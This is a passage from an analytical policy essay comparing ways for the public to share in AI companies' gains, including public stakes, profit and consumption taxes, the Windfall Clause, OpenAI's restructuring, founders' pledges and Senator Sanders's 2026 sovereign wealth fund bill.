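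Timing also matters in taxation, because a levy on existing wealth cannot discourage anyone from creating that wealth. In the model in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), an unexpected one-time levy on capital therefore does less harm than a continuing tax on its returns. But the levy has to be a surprise, and investors have to believe that the government won't repeat it. People who had just watched a government take half of every large AI company would reasonably wonder whether it would do the same to the next generation of companies, and Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the idea is impractical. Senator Sanders's bill, a one-time levy of 50 percent payable in shares, comes close to this design, but its targets have had notice since June 2026.

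### Five kinds of claim

Besides shares, the public could hold options or a claim to a percentage of the company's revenue. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so its holder uses it only if the share price has risen above that price. The company would owe the revenue payments whether or not it made a profit.

The other two claims are taxes on profit. They differ in how they treat the normal return, which is the minimum return investors need before they will invest. If investors need 8 percent, a $100 million data centre earning $30 million a year has a normal return of $8 million and above-normal profit of $22 million. An ordinary capital tax applies to the whole $30 million, while a tax on above-normal profit applies only to the $22 million.

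| Claim | Who bears losses | If the company moves abroad | How a later government could end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | The public, up to what it paid for them | The shares stay valid, but owners may shift business to another firm | Sell them or give them back |
| Options | The public, up to what it paid for the options | As for shares, unless the contract covers successor firms | Sell them or let them expire |
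| Slice of revenue | The company, which owes money even in bad years | Nothing changes if the law taxes sales to domestic customers | Repeal the law or end the contract |
| Tax on above-normal profit | Mostly the owners; the state collects nothing in bad years | Owners can book the profit in a low-tax country | Cut the rate or repeal it |
| Ordinary capital tax | Mostly the owners, as above | Existing data centres stay, but new ones may go elsewhere | Cut the rate or repeal it |

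The state bears part of the losses under profit taxes too, because companies can usually deduct old losses from later profits. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the federal rate of 21 percent, deducting those losses would eventually save the company about $9 billion in tax, so a profit tax might bring in very little for years after the company became extremely valuable.

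Moving abroad is easier for an AI developer than for an oil company. A model is a file, so a company can hold it in a low-tax country and license it to itself from there. A tax on sales avoids this problem because customers stay where they are. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. But companies can pass this kind of tax on to customers more easily than a tax on exceptional profits.

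Options suit a government that is already bearing a company's risk. When the United States rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it guaranteed the company's loans in return for options, which it later sold for $311 million. Jonathan Hillman cites this deal in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, arguing that without the options, taxpayers would have borne the risk of loss with almost no chance of gain. The same reasoning would apply if a government guaranteed the debts of a company building data centres.

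### One company, three futures

A 5 percent stake in a company worth $852 billion is worth $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 5 percent of that every year would distribute $2.13 billion, or about $6 for each American. Columbia Gorge News applied the same 5 percent payout to the $7 trillion that Sanders expects his fund to hold and got about $1,045 a person.

The cheque is larger only because the claim is larger, a 50 percent stake in each of the largest AI companies instead of 5 percent of one. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the CFR podcast, considered a claim between the two, in which citizens under 18 would share 5 percent of the 12 biggest American companies involved in AI, including Apple. Each would get one payment of a little under $20,000.

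To compare the five claims, suppose the $852 billion company earns a yearly profit of 5 percent of its value on revenue of $213 billion. Investors have put in $200 billion, on which the normal return is 8 percent, or $16 billion a year. These figures are invented, and so are the tax rates in the table, which are set so that every claim except the options brings in $2.13 billion a year if nothing changes. Suppose also that revenue halves if the company's value falls by 90 percent and rises fivefold if its value rises tenfold, while profit stays at 5 percent of value. Each year the fund pays out 5 percent of the value of its shares, or of its gain on the options.

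| Claim | Value falls 90% | Value unchanged | Value rises tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the shares | $0.21bn | $2.13bn | $21.3bn ($64 a person) |
| Options on 5% at today's price | 0 | 0 | $19.2bn ($57) |
| 1% of revenue | $1.07bn | $2.13bn | $10.7bn ($32) |
| 8% tax on above-normal profit | 0 | $2.13bn | $32.8bn ($98) |
| 5% tax on all profit | $0.21bn | $2.13bn | $21.3bn ($64) |

The revenue claim is the best one if the company does badly and the worst if it does very well. It also does some damage to a struggling company by taking a quarter of its profit. Someone worried about lock-in should probably give most weight to the last column, because if the company collapses there is no great fortune to share. On that basis, the tax on above-normal profit ranks first and the revenue claim last.

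The 5 percent stake and the 5 percent tax on all profit bring in the same amount in every case. A tax on profit is in effect a non-voting stake that the government gets without buying it. The economist Dean Baker has proposed replacing the corporate tax with public ownership of an equivalent percentage of each company (TaxProf Blog, 2026). On these assumptions, the choice between the two depends on which one lasts and who has control under each.

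Dilution makes the tax better than an otherwise equivalent stake. If the company grew tenfold partly by issuing one new share for every two existing ones, the public's 5 percent stake would shrink to 3.3 percent and its yearly payment to $14.2 billion. A 5 percent tax would still bring in $21.3 billion, however many shares the company issued.

The table also leaves out the price of each claim. If the government had to pay the market price, it would spend $42.6 billion on the shares and lose $38.3 billion of it in the bad case. If an option cost half as much as a share, which is plausible for a five-year option on a volatile company, the same $42.6 billion would buy options on 10 percent of the company. If the company's value rose tenfold, the options would be worth $767 billion, against $426 billion for the shares, but the government would lose all its money if the price did not rise. Options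 are therefore the cheapest way to claim part of an extreme outcome, but they are a poor way to raise money otherwise.

### The case for taxes

Taxes can partly avoid the timing problem. A government that buys or negotiates stakes has to choose companies and agree on a price. A general tax on above-normal profit requires neither, and it applies to any company that earns such profit, including one that doesn't exist yet.

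Korinek and Lockwood's main argument is that a government can, in principle, tax above-normal profit very heavily without losing any investment, because by definition investors did not need that profit to go ahead. Suppose investors need a return of 8 percent, and a planned data centre would earn 9 percent. A 50 percent tax on all profit leaves them 4.5 percent, so they do not build it. A 50 percent tax on only the profit above 8 percent leaves them 8.5 percent, so they build it.

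The tax authority has to tell extra profit from a reward for risk, and with AI companies this is very hard. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten laboratories, nine of them fail, and the tenth becomes worth $110 billion. The investors as a group have made 10 percent, even though the winner's $100 billion gain looks like a windfall. A tax of half that gain would leave them with $60 billion of the $100 billion they put in, and they wouldn't invest again.

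Korinek and Lockwood describe the theoretical solution, a tax that treats gains and losses alike. In this example the state would collect $50 billion from the winner and pay $45 billion to the investors in the nine failures, keeping half of the overall gain. A legislature seems unlikely to vote for those payments. Governments that tax windfalls usually look only at the winners, as Britain did with its privatised utilities in 1997.

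Partly for this reason, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax while AI is displacing workers. They prove that a constant tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to taking 20 percent of all wages and 20 percent of existing wealth. The tax reaches existing wealth gradually, as its owners spend it, without discouraging new investment.

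Taxing capital directly would harm output more than taxing consumption, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also favours consumption taxes during the transition for that reason. The paper notes that these taxes are generally regressive, since poorer people spend a larger share of their income. To address this, Korinek and Lockwood propose paying out the proceeds equally. Under a 25 percent tax, someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay $10,000 and someone who spends $4 million would pay $1 million, but both would receive the same payment.

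A consumption tax does much less about lock-in than about living standards. An owner who keeps shares for their votes, or uses the income to buy competitors, pays no consumption tax on either. Korinek and Lockwood expect something like this at a later stage, when a few owners already have everything they want to consume and reinvest nearly all their returns. The government would then have to tax AI capital itself. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4 percent a year. In a variant where the capital yields 20 percent a year, the best tax rate is about 11 percent.

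Taxes on particular AI products are a weaker option. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports doubts that officials could define a robot for tax purposes. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains that a tax on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, is unlikely to both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because a sharp drop in AI use would leave little to tax. Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on tokens that consumers buy but not on those that businesses use, since a tax on business use would discourage production.

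The Cato Institute (2026) denies that AI has reduced labour's share of income or that the tax code favours capital. If that is right, claims that pay only when AI profits become enormous, such as options or a tax on above-normal profit, would cost the owners very little. A sceptic therefore has less reason to object to them than to a new levy on all capital.

### Are shares harder to take away?

Korinek and Lockwood list public funds and widely held shares among the preparations a government could make now, because shares insure it against losing revenue from taxes on wages. If AI replaces workers, that revenue falls sharply, but the shares are likely to rise sharply. If AI stalls, the fund earns modest returns and the government still has its wage taxes.

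Advocates of shares add that any later legislature can cut or repeal a tax. In 2017, Congress cut the federal rate on company profits from 35 to 21 percent in a single act. Repealing the 5 percent profit tax in the tenfold case would return all $21.3 billion a year to the owners.

Governments give up shares too, often quickly. The US government owned about 60 percent of General Motors and 92 percent of the insurer AIG after the 2008 financial crisis, and it had sold both stakes at market price by about 2013. A government that sells shares still has the money, unless it sells them cheaply to people with influence, as Russia did in 1995. Shares are therefore safer than a tax, which can be repealed, but they need protection against being sold too cheaply.

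The legal form matters as well. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or the next could undo a stake that rests on a private contract, without the public having any say. They developed the idea behind Sanders's bill, a tax payable in newly issued shares, which a later government would need a new law to reverse. They have an obvious interest in preferring their own design, but their point about contracts seems right.

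Shares also make it harder to hide profits. Companies have an incentive to report high profits to shareholders and low profits to the tax office, and a government that is paid in shares benefits from the higher figure. The drawback is that the government then wants the share price to rise. A critic quoted by TaxProf Blog asks how the fund's managers should vote when what is good for investors is bad for the public, for example when a safety rule would reduce profits. A government that only collects taxes has no shareholder vote and never faces that choice directly, although it would feel some of the same pressure if it depended on AI taxes.

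Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that a fund cannot both keep its votes and pay out 5 percent a year, because technology companies pay very small dividends and the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash. A fund that started with 50 percent of a company and sold a twentieth of its holding every year would own 30 percent after ten years. That would still be a very large block, so the fund would lose voting power, but slowly. The effect of the sales on share prices may be a greater problem. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, nearly four times what Anthropic raised in its flotation, and it is far from clear that the market could absorb that much without prices falling.

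### The opposite of Russia's mistake

The public could pay a great deal for AI companies that turn out to be worth much less, whereas the Russian state gave up good companies for very little. Investors set OpenAI's latest price by buying less than 1 percent of it, and nobody knows what a buyer would pay for the rest. Mallaby doubts the earlier price too, estimating that only about a third of the $122 billion had really been raised. Lichtenberg reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter at the time.

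Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies like these "a bailout in a blazer". The description fits share purchases better than a levy payable in shares or a gift of them, since neither of those sends public money to the company or its investors. Money spent on newly issued shares goes to the company and pays for more losses, while money spent on existing shares goes to the early investors. In the bad case above, taxpayers would have handed $38.3 billion, or $114 per American, to the people whose fortunes the policy was supposed to limit, in the hope of getting $6 each a year.

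Even a free stake might commit the public to a rescue later. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI offered the government 5 percent of itself partly to show investors that Washington was on its side and would steer contracts towards it. Earlier, after the government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, the commerce secretary telephoned the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel as a supplier. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, worries that a fund would mainly shield AI companies from regulation and competition. He also notes that the United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow any money it used to buy shares.

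On 20 November 2026, as Nvidia's shares fell, watchdog groups asked Congress to promise not to rescue the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* (2026). Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, had already urged policymakers to prepare to refuse a bailout. Such a promise would be useful, but a frightened legislature can break it quickly. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion for the banks less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed.

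The government has more control over whether it pays for its claim. If the company in the example lost 90 percent of its value, a fund that had received its shares for free would still have $4.3 billion in stock, while a fund that had borrowed to buy them would have the same stock and owe $42.6 billion.

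## Binding companies to share future gains

A government that gets a claim on a company's future gains for free cannot lose money on it, and owners are most willing to give such a claim away while nobody knows what it will be worth. A windfall commitment applies the same idea without needing a government, because a company or its owners promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large gains. The hard part is holding them to the promise later, when keeping it costs far more than making it did.

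### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract under which an AI company would donate part of its profits if they ever reached an extreme level, set at about 1 percent of the world's total output. O'Keefe explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that doubts about whether directors could legally sign such a contract had stalled the idea until he researched the law in 2018. None of the leading AI companies appears to have signed one.

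The share a company gives away rises in steps, like income tax rates. The steps depend on the company's pre-tax profits as a percentage of world output, so inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger the clause. The table applies the illustrative rates to a company that earns $3 trillion in a year when world output is $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

| Part of the profits, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share given away | Payment |
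| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | Anything more | 50% | 0 |

The company would owe $370.8 billion, or 12.4 percent of its profits. It always keeps at least half of any extra dollar, so it never gains by earning less. The 1 percent band roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity. It also has a legal purpose, because a company that has made small payments for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

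The threshold is very high. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the only company with profits above 0.1 percent of world output was the oil producer Saudi Aramco, and they found no company in history that had reached 1 percent. The $852 billion company in the previous section would earn $426 billion a year if its value rose tenfold. Under these rates it would owe about $3.1 billion, while a 5 percent public stake would bring in $21.3 billion.

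The clause also applies to each company separately, so it would collect less if the same profits were split among several companies. One company earning 9 percent of world output would give away 18 percent of its profits. Ten companies earning 0.9 percent each would give away less than 1 percent of the same total profits. The rates are only an illustration, so negotiators could lower the thresholds, but companies would then have more reason to refuse.

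### Who would receive the money

The other party to the contract would be the body that receives the donations. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities:

- **A grant-making fund.** Experts would pay for the projects that do the most for human welfare, and none of them could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country.
- **A trust for everyone.** Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary and could sue trustees who misused the money.
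- **A fund for useful AI.** Teams would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

American courts usually enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gives nothing in return. Courts in New York and California also require evidence that somebody acted on the promise, for example by setting up the organization that would receive the gift.

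### Why directors might be allowed to sign

Directors must act in their company's interests, which may prevent them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, defer to directors who think a donation will help the business, as long as the amount is reasonable. The tax rule that lets companies deduct donations of up to 10 percent of their income is one guide to what is reasonable. The $370.8 billion payment would exceed that limit.

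O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to Facebook's 2005 grant of stock options to Mark Zuckerberg. The options later earned him more than $5.3 billion, but the grant looks excessive only in hindsight. In their example, a company has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. A shareholder who objected would have about three years from the signing to sue.

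This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of owing $370.8 billion a year, starting in ten years. The same method gives an expected cost of about $129 billion, roughly 200 times the earlier estimate, and a board would struggle to justify that as an ordinary gift. Anthropic and OpenAI would have more freedom than most companies because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

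### Would a company sign, and would the promise hold?

A company might sign a clause to share future gains in order to please its staff, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also argue that a company should not assume business as usual would continue if it declined, because legislatures might take more than the clause would if a few firms became enormously rich while many people lost their jobs.

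This kind of fear has a precedent. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made so much money from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the profits.

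Lawyers could block the simpler ways to escape the contract. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the whole group's profits. It could try to pay everything out as dividends first, but the law requires a company to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. If it sold its AI business to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain from the sale only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth.

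Taxes create a different problem because the clause applies to profits before tax. If the government taxed profits at over 50 percent, a company in the clause's top bracket could owe more than 100 percent of an extra dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a well-designed worldwide tax replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether a tax qualifies. They would prefer good taxes in many respects, but O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, point out that the clause requires persuading only individual companies, not a political majority.

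Investors might also prefer companies that have not signed. The proposed solution is to give the receiving body non-voting shares or options instead of cash, and to let the company sell new shares with a stronger claim on profits. This protects new investors partly by weakening the public's claim.

The company's power is a harder problem than loopholes. A company that owed a windfall payment would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might outspend the recipients in court or corrupt officials. They suggest giving the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. The two parties to a contract can also agree to change it, and if the company chooses the people who run the receiving body, it in effect controls both sides of that negotiation.

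### Does a promise to share calm a race?

Who controls the money also affects whether the clause would make companies more careful. If a chief executive could direct the donations to favourite political causes, winning would become more attractive. Losing would also be worse for rivals who expected to own a little of the winner through their investments. Companies can avoid this by agreeing on the same independent recipients in advance.

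*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race to build very powerful AI to study how a windfall clause affects safety. Each company has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

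Enmity, *e*, measures how much a company dislikes losing. It is 0 if the company considers a rival's victory as good as its own and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When companies know each other's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by *Δ* chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ* is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

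Now suppose the winner must donate a fraction *τ* of the prize, and let *d* measure on the same scale how much companies dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If *d* is 0.25 and the winner gives away two-thirds, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader can then choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.83 of the prize, counting the value it places on the donations, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.67. The winner gains by giving away two-thirds because the prize, which would otherwise probably be destroyed, is then certain to survive.

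The result holds only if a disaster would hurt everyone equally, nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and companies don't dislike the recipients too much. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, which today would include laboratories in China. With two companies and mid-range values for the other factors, companies that don't yet know who leads would agree to give everything away only if *d* is no more than about 0.4. Once they know who leads, some acceptable clause exists whenever *d* is 0.5 or less, unless the leader is so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway.

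Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign a clause to share future gains as the race gets more dangerous, for example because more competitors join. They also find that companies that signed early would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, although the leader would like a weaker clause. They conclude that an early promise is credible.

That conclusion covers withdrawal during the race, but the temptation is greater afterwards. By then the winner has already had the safety benefit, and it could raise its payoff from 0.83 to 1 by refusing to donate. The model assumes that companies keep their pledges. A clause modest enough for companies to sign might also do very little to make them more careful. With the 12.4 percent donation from the example above, the leader's safety rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 56 percent.

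### How OpenAI's profit cap disappeared

OpenAI made the most ambitious real promise of this kind. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above the caps on investors' returns would belong to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated a profit cap with each later investor and expected these caps to be lower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. But OpenAI had also warned in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In 2023 *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times within ten years.

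In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets, and OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the conversion, compares the old structure, the proposal and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

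| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's ordinary stake | About 2% | About 9–19%, from press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Profits above the caps | All of them | None | None, but extra shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years |
| Control | Full control of management | None | Appoints the board and can block unsafe releases |

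Whether the public gained from the restructuring depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Ignoring the small ordinary stake, the old structure would have given the nonprofit all of the company's value above the capped holders' combined maximum payout, while the new one gives it 26% of the total value. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so suppose they add up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth $250 billion and its new one $325 billion. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the old claim would be worth $9 trillion and the new one $2.6 trillion.

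The extra shares would narrow that gap by an amount OpenAI has not revealed, and new share issues would widen it. In this example, the nonprofit gave up a claim worth more in an extreme success for one worth more in an ordinary success. Windfall commitments are meant for extreme success, so the exchange removed most of the commitment's purpose, even though it left the nonprofit very rich.

### What the attorneys general required

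The nonprofit could not simply agree to this change with its own company. In the United States a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. As the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for conditions, which the California Department of Justice (2025) set out in a signed memorandum:

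- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights.

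These conditions mostly protect control rather than money. Delaware hired an investment bank to examine the deal, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither state restored the cap. In October 2024, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that control of OpenAI alone was worth at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025).

Weissman also called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain points out that nearly the same people sit on both boards, and that two-thirds of shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any year. It still judges the outcome much better than the original proposal. The foundation's extra shares also depend on rapid growth, which gives its safety committee a reason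 to favour speed.

OpenAI's foundation has distributed little of its $167 billion so far. In 2025 it granted $41 million to more than 200 organisations. It then approved $1 billion of commitments in about eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. The $1 billion is 0.6 percent of its assets. A payout of 5 percent, the usual yearly minimum for American private foundations, would be more than $8 billion.

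### California's health insurers

California regulators had dealt with a similar conversion in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that had grown with the help of tax exemptions. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it owed the public nothing because the parent was still a nonprofit, and later offered about $100 million over 20 years.

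The state's Department of Corporations, under pressure from consumer groups and legislators, insisted that the full value of the charity's assets stay in charitable use. In 1996 Blue Cross agreed to give more than $3 billion in cash and shares, about 30 times its earlier offer, to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

This was possible because the regulator could refuse permission, the law already established who the assets belonged to, and WellPoint's shares had a market price that made a low valuation hard to defend. Another insurer, Health Net, had no such price when it converted earlier, in 1992. Its executives bought a fifth of the company for about $1.5 million, and four years later their shares were worth about $300 million.

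OpenAI's case was harder because outside investors already owned claims on the business and the profits above the caps had no observable price. Under the Blue Cross settlement, the new foundations had to sell their shares over the following years, so they received the insurer's value at the time but little of its later growth. Anthem bought WellPoint in 2004 for more than $16 billion, although WellPoint had grown partly by buying other insurers.

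### Founders' promises

Owners can also pledge their own shares. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of theirs, about a tenth of the company. Together with the company's Public Benefit Fund, the founders' pledge is worth roughly $165 billion at the offer price, close to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions and that the company would match their donations. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and Altman signed it in 2024, though Altman held no equity in OpenAI when it restructured the following year.

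The Giving Pledge is the best evidence of what such promises produce. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started it in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away more than half of their wealth, during their lifetimes or in their wills, but signing it creates no legal obligation. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, examined the 57 Americans who signed in the first year. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent, or 166 percent after inflation. Of the 22 American signers from any year who had died, eight had given away half of their wealth. Only one living couple from the first year, John and Laura Arnold, had done so.

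These figures are less damning than they look. American share prices rose by more than 400 percent over the same period, so the signers' fortunes would probably have grown faster without their gifts. Most signers are alive and have until death to comply. But about four-fifths of the money they gave went to private foundations, which the donors or their families often control. A founder who moves shares into a family foundation gives up personal wealth but keeps much of the influence it brings.

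A pledge without a timetable is hard to keep if the pledged shares grow in value. Each Anthropic founder has promised about $16 billion of shares. If the shares gained 10 percent a year and a founder gave away $1 billion every year, the founder would still have about $25 billion left to give after ten years. To finish giving, a founder would have to transfer the shares early. The charity Founders Pledge offers a binding contract under which entrepreneurs give a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares, but those who never sell owe nothing.

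Companies have kept smaller promises. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1 percent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year.

### The company's own country or the world?

Divided equally, the $370.8 billion would come to nearly $1,100 for each person in the United States, or about $45 for each person in the world. Divided among only the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would come to about $460 each, more than 40 percent of a year's income at $3 a day.

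O'Keefe and colleagues take worldwide sharing as their default. A national tax would mostly help citizens of the countries where AI companies operate, which are already rich, and most other governments cannot tax those companies. They also hope that countries with a share in the gains would have less reason to obstruct or race the leader. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that people everywhere have some claim to compensation because AI systems draw on centuries of human effort recorded in their training data.

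The main argument for sharing gains within a company's home country is that the promise is more likely to last. The home government can tax a company that refuses to pay, while a worldwide trust has to rely on some country's courts. Voters may also defend payments they receive more readily than payments that go abroad. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government 5 percent of the company, which would favour Americans in this way (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

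In the OpenAI settlement, Delaware named all of humanity as the beneficiary, while California's memorandum records that the charity's assets in the state "benefit the People of California" and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there, subject to its directors' legal duties. On these terms, a promise to the whole world could remain in force under a national legal system, but someone in Malawi who thought the foundation had neglected its mission would have to persuade an American state official to act.

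## Taking public stakes in AI companies

A government that already holds shares in an AI company does not have to rely on the company to keep an old promise. In 2026 Sam Altman and Senator Sanders each proposed that the American public own shares in AI companies. Altman suggested that each leading laboratory give up about 5 percent of its equity, and Sanders introduced a bill to take 50 percent. The US government's acquisition of about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 is an example of how a government can come to hold such a stake.

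### OpenAI's offer

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth AI brings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relays an early July *Financial Times* report of a proposal for every leading American AI developer to put 5 percent of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At November's valuations, 5 percent of OpenAI and 5 percent of Anthropic would together be worth about $138 billion. Google and Meta develop AI inside much larger companies, and nobody has said whether they would contribute shares in the parent or in a new AI subsidiary.

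The condition that rivals match the offer is sensible because OpenAI's shareholders would otherwise bear the whole cost of improving the industry's reputation. But it also means OpenAI owes nothing if the others refuse. None of them had agreed when the report appeared. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no talks with the White House about a stake.

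OpenAI had other reasons to want the government's goodwill. Six days before the report, it had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour.

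President Trump liked the general idea and told reporters in June that the public could become "a partner" of the AI companies. His officials disagreed about how to do it. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

Anthropic has supported national funds with stakes in AI, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more weight on taxes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes a June essay in which he suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Elon Musk has proposed cheques from the federal government but has not offered shares.

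### Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 18 June 2026, would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. They would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of every class of stock. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury.

Besides the laboratories, the bill covers companies that run large AI data centres, make chips or computers for them, or build advanced robots, so it would reach the suppliers that now collect much of the income from AI. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion of shares, about 50 times the value of a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and Anthropic.

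Sanders justifies the tax by describing AI as a public resource, built from the books, art, code and conversations of many generations. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that funds such as Norway's and Alaska's hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The American government never owned the writing that companies used to train their models. If the people who produced it do have a claim, the bill would still pay nothing to the many who live abroad.

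#### The tax would keep applying

This tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares, even as pay for its employees, though Sanders's office calls it a one-time tax. Every new share sold to an investor would require another free share for the fund. This would keep the fund's stake from being diluted, as an ordinary public stake would be, but it would also make raising money expensive.

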